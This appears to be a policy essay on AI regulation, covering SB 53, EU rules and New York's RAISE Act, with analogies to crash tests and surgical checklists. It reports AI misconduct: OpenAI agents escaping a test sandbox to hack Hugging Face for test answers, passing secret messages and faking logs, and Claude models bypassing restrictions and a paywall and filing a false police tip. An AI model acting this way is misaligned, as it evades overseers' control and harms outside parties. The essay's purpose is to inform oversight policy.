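Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, in which it argues how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. The reports cover, among other dangers, automated research and development, where AI speeds up the building of more powerful AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets its safety framework's threshold for this danger if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. With the threshold at two, it matters a good deal whether a company describes its acceleration as "less than two" or "about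 two".

METR (2026) had already criticised the R&D section of the previous report, from February 2026. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. A check on whether Anthropic had completed a risk assessment would not have caught the weaknesses in its evidence.

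By August, Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on its best task-based R&D tests, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models' AI R&D abilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on internal data and judgement. It said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster but, as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), not yet twice as fast.

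*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's report with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it understated the acceleration by omitting how close that guess was to two and that the true figure might be higher.

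METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR could reach these conclusions because it had much more access than outside evaluators usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

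Most of the METR team judged that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Because these ranges are so wide, the evidence supports METR's argument that Anthropic should have written "roughly two" better than it supports a claim that the true figure was above two.

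METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The public can therefore check only part of the assessment, although METR was allowed to describe which important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk under assessment. But the redaction also benefits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much of it the concern justifies.

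According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, responded on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to determine. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. That same week, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought the company had already crossed it.

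Anthropic's reports also contain bad news. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers for chemical and biological risks, which are filters that screen a model's use. Another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with revealing much new information that it did not have to disclose. A developer that published less would have given METR and others fewer statements to criticize, so regulators should be careful not to treat a lack of known errors as a sign of better testing.

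### Crash tests and deaths on the road

Car safety has a much longer record of tests that influence what firms build. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, introduced a narrow frontal crash test. The outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Many cars did badly at first because the barrier missed the main structures that absorb crash energy, and manufacturers then strengthened their designs.

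In 2016, IIHS ran its driver-side crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of which had its top rating of "good" on the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned "good" on both sides. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated "poor" on the passenger side. The manufacturers had broken no rule, and the driver's side was safer. But a buyer who assumed the rating covered the whole car would have been wrong about the passenger seat. In response, IIHS began rating the passenger side as well.

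Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully ran the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this on purpose, but nothing in OpenAI's findings on test recognition suggests similar intent.

Crash tests have earned a good deal of trust because researchers have compared the ratings with road deaths. IIHS found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original moderate-overlap frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". In its original side test, drivers of "good" cars were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of "poor" ones, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Such studies can't adjust for every difference between people who buy safe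 cars and people who don't, but those differences are unlikely to explain effects this large. Once almost every new car passed the side test, IIHS made it harder, and in 2021 only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested earned a "good" rating.

Predictive validity is the link between a test score and the later outcome it stands for. AI developers have not established this link for dangerous-capability evaluations. The two previously unknown V8 flaws connect a score to real software, a connection most tests lack, but they don't show that higher-scoring models later cause more harm.

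To show that test scores predict harm, researchers would have to record models' scores before release and then compare the models on a harm common enough to measure. Cybersecurity is the most promising area, because attacks are common and investigators can sometimes tell which tools the attackers used. If models scoring 80% on exploit tests were later used in several times as many successful attacks, per million users, as models scoring 40%, regulators would have a decent reason to base duties on the score.

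Safeguards would complicate the comparison. OpenAI strengthened its protections because Astra reached the Critical level, so if Astra contributes to few attacks, it would be unclear whether the protections worked or the score exaggerated the danger. Car ratings don't have this problem, because a poor rating doesn't lower a car's speed limit. Researchers would need to compare models with similar safeguards, or study open-weight models, whose users can often remove the safeguards. But developers can't see who is using their open-weight models or what for.

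There are no past AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons to compare with benchmark scores. The nearest substitute is a controlled trial in which some volunteers get a model's help with a harmless but realistic laboratory task and others do not. If the volunteers with the model succeeded more often, that would show that it adds to people's practical ability. Researchers could then check whether models with higher benchmark scores give more help. This would test the benchmark against something closer to harm than a score, but it would still not measure harm directly.

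## Published safety frameworks and process checklists

A dangerous-capability evaluation reduces risk only if the developer acts on the result. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act specifies which safeguards a given score requires. Both leave most of that decision to the developer, which writes its own safety framework.

### From the plan to the penalty

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses them, and its use of outside assessors.

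With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that summarises the risk assessments it made under the framework, the results, and how far outsiders took part. It also sends the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

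The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misdescribes its compliance or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether one missing assessment for three models would be one violation or three. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish the shorter report required of it faces no fine under that clause.

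A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for counting as large, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum penalty, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million for the second company.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out similar steps in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories write a framework, assess each covered model under it, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report to the Commission.

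OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its European one. For example, it defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model helps about as much as public sources do. The definition of Tier 3 nearly matches that of the "Critical" level OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

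### What an official can check

| Duty under SB 53 | What an official can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | It is online and covers the ten topics | Whether its thresholds and safeguards are adequate |
| Publish a report with each new model | It contains the required summaries | Whether the assessments were any good |
| Justify material changes | A justification appears within 30 days | Whether the change increased the risk |
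| Comply with the framework | The developer did what it promised | Whether it promised enough |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | The statements match the facts | Risks the developer never examined |

The first three duties mostly test whether documents exist. The duty to comply tests conduct, but its strictness depends on how the promise is worded. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the developer's use of third parties, and OpenAI's description begins, "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts". A company could write this, consult nobody, and still comply. OpenAI also promises to assess the whole framework at least once every 12 months. An official could check this from a dated document, but the date wouldn't show whether the assessment was thorough.

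Precise promises make breaches easier for outsiders to see. Gallagher gives an example from xAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, the company published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49%, though one score just under the limit doesn't show that the company aimed for it.

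Google had made a looser promise, to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that its existing evaluations still applied and that additional ones had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Gallagher considers this an evasion. The article comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these issues, but the gap in scores makes it hard to accept that the existing evaluations still applied.

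SB 53 gives no one the power to reject a framework whose safeguards are too weak. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat how detailed frameworks must be as something California has yet to decide. They also reasonably defend the law's design as a way to produce evidence for later policy. On that view, even a vague framework is useful because it shows legislators what companies will not promise voluntarily.

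As written, the EU's rules go further than California's. The AI Act itself requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission could argue that a company had followed its framework and still done too little. California's attorney general would have to find a broken promise, a missing document or a misleading statement.

### Why let developers write the plan

Coglianese and Crum think AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed requirements. They would instead have each firm repeatedly plan, act, check the results and correct the plan. The plan would describe what a system is for, how it could fail and whom it could harm. The firm might also have to test the system by attacking it and show its records to regulators or auditors.

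Coglianese and Crum give the example of an autonomous test car that killed a woman crossing a dark Arizona street in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't identify her as a pedestrian, and the human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. This is speculative, but it shows how a plan could address a danger that no rule yet covered.

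They also do not reject every fixed requirement. Where a risk is well understood, such as a user asking a chatbot how to harm themselves, they accept that a law could prescribe the response, for example by requiring the chatbot to give details of a crisis line. They cite lower toxic emissions and fewer foodborne illnesses after rules required planning in those fields, but warn that good results are never guaranteed.

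The argument works best when the firm wants roughly what the regulator wants and mainly lacks care or foresight, because having to plan can then expose problems the firm would choose to fix. It works less well when a safeguard would make the firm lose its lead over competitors. For riskier systems, Coglianese and Crum propose stricter oversight, which could include a regulator's approval of the plan, a step SB 53 does not require.

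### Anthropic withdraws a promise

A firm that writes its own standard can also lower it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was unusually strict. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that it defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

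Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that a pause by one developer while others continued without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the industry's pace. Anthropic added that the industry hadn't reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

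Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But the incentive is a clear case of the problem behind Goodhart's law, because the more burdensome it is for a company to cross a threshold, the more it gains by concluding that it hasn't.

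The argument from competition is plausible, although Anthropic also benefited commercially from the change, and nobody can test what a pause would have done. If the argument is right, it supports a minimum standard that binds every developer. SB 53 doesn't set one, because it requires competitors to publish frameworks but not to adopt comparable safeguards.

SB 53 wouldn't have stopped the change either. According to Gallagher, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law shortly before it took effect, which defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. The pause commitment was therefore in a voluntary policy. Even if it had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days.

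Defenders of the change can fairly say that Anthropic had never hidden this possibility. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post written alongside the announcement, notes that the policy had always been open to revision. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. By July 8, 2026, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed four further versions. Coglianese and Crum's approach calls for frequent revision, but an official who only checks for timely updates can't tell whether a policy is improving or getting weaker.

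### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and an early public dispute over compliance with SB 53 soon followed. As a precaution, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity, a first for the company. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but it couldn't rule this out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks.

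OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards for models rated High. Some are meant to stop customers from misusing the model. Others apply when OpenAI uses the model heavily for its own work, and deal with misalignment, meaning that the model acts against its developer's intentions. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not putting the misalignment safeguards in place.

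OpenAI had already addressed this point in the system card, where it called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous.

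OpenAI used two standards of proof, which is the weakest part of its defence. It applied the High rating for hacking because it couldn't rule the ability out. But it withheld the safeguards for autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability, while acknowledging that it lacked robust tests for it. The card also described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis.

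OpenAI did have some protection. It had been monitoring internal use for five months and took the results as a sign that the model was unlikely to misbehave. But it reviewed the activity only afterwards, and accepted that this couldn't prevent harm as a full safeguard would.

If OpenAI had published the same clarification, with a justification, a week before the release, the model, its safeguards and the risk would have been the same, but the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, made a similar point when he called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

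The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework as a separate document for legal purposes and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach.

In July, two other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) reported Johnston's argument that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer use its February defence. That seems right for the models involved, which reportedly worked independently for days, but the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same.

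*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that by September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations during the year. One complaint was that OpenAI hadn't published the new framework's risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

The framework's text partly supports each side. OpenAI says that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. The omission matters little for cyberattacks, because OpenAI published Astra's "Critical" rating, which is roughly equivalent to Tier 3. The complaint about loss of control is stronger. The Preparedness Framework has no such category, so readers wouldn't find the missing assessment there, and SB 53 requires developers to summarise the assessments they make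 under their legal framework.

On September 29, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The investigation concerns the Hugging Face incident, not the February release. In August, OpenAI had asked California to go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. One industry executive said a monitoring rule could also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

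### When hospitals had to use a checklist

Nobody has measured whether AI safety frameworks reduce harm. The best evidence on a required safety process comes from surgery, where researchers could count deaths before and after hospitals adopted a checklist.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the instrument count. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

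Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt a checklist and, from 2010, required them to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption in 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

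If the checklist had cut deaths by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, about 400 patients would have died in the later period, but about 690 did. The result doesn't rule out a smaller benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. Even a 10% fall would have meant about 75 fewer deaths in three months.

One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's very high compliance figures came from the hospitals themselves. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that the result probably occurred because teams weren't really using the checklist. In a small American study, *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the checks before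 the first cut. No team completed all of those checks in any of the operations.

Weak training could produce the same result. The eight hospitals had local teams to introduce the checklist and researchers collecting data, while Ontario had no standard programme of team training. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) studied a programme that taught staff at hospitals for US military veterans to hold checklist-guided briefings, in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*. Yearly surgical deaths fell 18% at the 74 hospitals that had completed the training and 7% at 34 that had not.

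The original study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals could explain some of the change, and staff may have been more careful because researchers were watching. It also recorded fewer than 100 deaths. In the four hospitals in richer countries, the closest match to Ontario, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. Ontario's hospitals started with lower death rates and may already have been doing many of the checks.

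A Norwegian trial is evidence that at least some of the benefit was real. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order, which helps to separate its effect from general improvement. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that change wasn't statistically significant. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist can prevent harm when teams use it properly, but that requiring its use to be reported doesn't ensure that they do. They can't show how much of Ontario's result came from box-ticking, poor training or a smaller benefit to begin with.

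Ontario's hospitals adopted a process that had already been tested on patients, whereas SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards without comparable evidence that they work. A regulator who only counted published frameworks could report near-perfect compliance, as Ontario did. To find out whether developers follow their frameworks, the regulator would need something like the observers in the children's operating rooms, such as inspectors who check a developer's logs to see whether the monitoring it promised was running while staff used the model.

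## Incident reports and the difficulty of counting rare harms

Researchers could measure the surgical checklist's effect because hospitals record deaths. An AI regulator could similarly count the harm that AI systems cause and tighten the rules when the count rises, instead of relying on compute figures, test scores or published frameworks. California and the EU already require developers to report some incidents, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. But California's definition of a reportable incident left out the best-known AI accident of 2026. The disasters these laws are mainly meant to prevent are also so rare that years can pass without one, whether or not the rules work.

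### The four clauses of California's definition

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
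3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it happens in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception clause covers an event that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, so most of the definition concerns harmful outcomes. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments to the bill added the words "death or bodily injury".

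In the whistleblower part of the same act, the clause on weights also covers damage to property, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. If someone stole a model's weights and used them to destroy a $20 million computer system without hurting anyone, the theft would be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower definition, but the developer would have no duty to report it.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The statute doesn't require the developer to report the cause or how many times the model had run without trouble, which a regulator would need to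 know to calculate the rate of incidents.

Members of the public can also file reports, through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year.

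### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, AI agents running on those models reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

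This was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but the clauses on loss of control and stolen weights didn't apply because nobody reported a death or injury. Nobody reported damage near $1 billion either, so the intrusion didn't count as a catastrophe.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that probably overstates the exclusion. It appears only in the deception clause and covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, outside investigators found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. If so, whether the clause applies depends on whether the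 agents' conduct showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute gives no test for that.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before the investigators published their evidence about the faked logs later that month. The office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. That is reasonable as a general rule, since the theft of an employee's password isn't evidence that a model is dangerous. But the July intrusion, though it lacked the casualties or damage needed to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, involved two of the three kinds of conduct listed there: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

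The public lost little information because of the gap in this case, since Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21. The gap matters more when a company says nothing. Mission Local describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI hadn't disclosed. It adds that SB 53 didn't cover that incident either. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because reports are confidential and the definition of an incident is narrow, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has had no incidents or just hasn't reported them.

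Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the intrusion. Its text supports that view fairly well. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. A developer could still have disputed how much the risk had increased, but it couldn't have declined to report on the grounds that nobody was injured.

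### Shorter deadlines and wider definitions

New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, according to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the state opened a portal for developers to register on November 10, 2026, and that its incident reports will also be exempt from public records law.

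New York uses almost the same definition as California, including the requirement that a loss of control cause death or bodily injury. If the law had been in force in July, the state would probably have received no report of the Hugging Face intrusion. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer that investigates slowly gets more time.

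EU rules cover more kinds of harm. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives its signatories deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other serious harms.

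The five-day category includes cyberattacks even if no one is injured, so a signatory whose model broke into another company's servers would probably have to tell the Commission. But at least one of the models in the July intrusion was still unreleased, and OpenAI could have argued that the duty didn't yet cover it.

### From a request for regulation to a lawsuit

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor for incidents such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI also wanted stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a monitoring duty would help in a way that a wider definition can't. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which makes the request more credible.

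California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the intrusion, and the subpoena followed at the end of September. On November 16, he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, but not SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The second is a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, which the state is using to argue that OpenAI's testing endangers the public.

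The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

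OpenAI responds that the state is singling it out. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. The company said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the claim that the problem is widespread, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions, which is central to the deception claim.

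The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. A court could instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people a misleading statement reached. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

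The lawsuit shows that a state can respond to an incident that its reporting law doesn't cover. This kind of liability comes closer to regulating harm directly than anything in SB 53. But Bonta filed four months after the intrusion, a judgment could take years, and the state has had to rely on OpenAI for much of the evidence.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic published its own list of incidents, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on October 9, 2026. The company reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

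In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune (October 2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, and other outlets reported that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In another incident, a model bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. Four advocacy groups list both incidents in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate suit against five AI companies.

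Neither event injured anyone, so neither fits California's clause on loss of control. Haiku 4.5 also belongs to Anthropic's line of smaller models and may not have needed enough training compute to count as a frontier model. Yet a false tip in a murder case could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The way the police handled it prevented that, and Anthropic's own monitoring didn't catch it for two months. Even a 72-hour deadline wouldn't have shortened that delay, since it starts only once the developer knows about the incident.

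### What a clean record can prove

Even a regulator that fixed all of this and learned of every disaster promptly would have trouble judging safety by counting disasters, because the count would nearly always be zero.

If each of n independent trials has a probability p of ending in disaster, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

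(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n deployments pass without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disaster rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 deployments without a disaster, the true rate could still be about 1 in 333. At that rate, a developer would expect about 300 disasters in its next 100,000 deployments. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need three million deployments without a disaster.

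The same formula can be applied to years of operation. To show that a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1% a year, a regulator would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe. With five developers, that would take 60 years.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the result of one trial doesn't affect the chances in another. Copies of a model have the same weights and so the same flaws, and an attacker who gets past a safeguard in one copy can try the same method on all the others. In the July intrusion, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. A regulator who counted those as 700 separate accidents would badly misjudge the odds, because the agents' actions were connected.

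Statisticians often correct for this by estimating how many independent trials the data are worth. If n trials fall into groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then roughly

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

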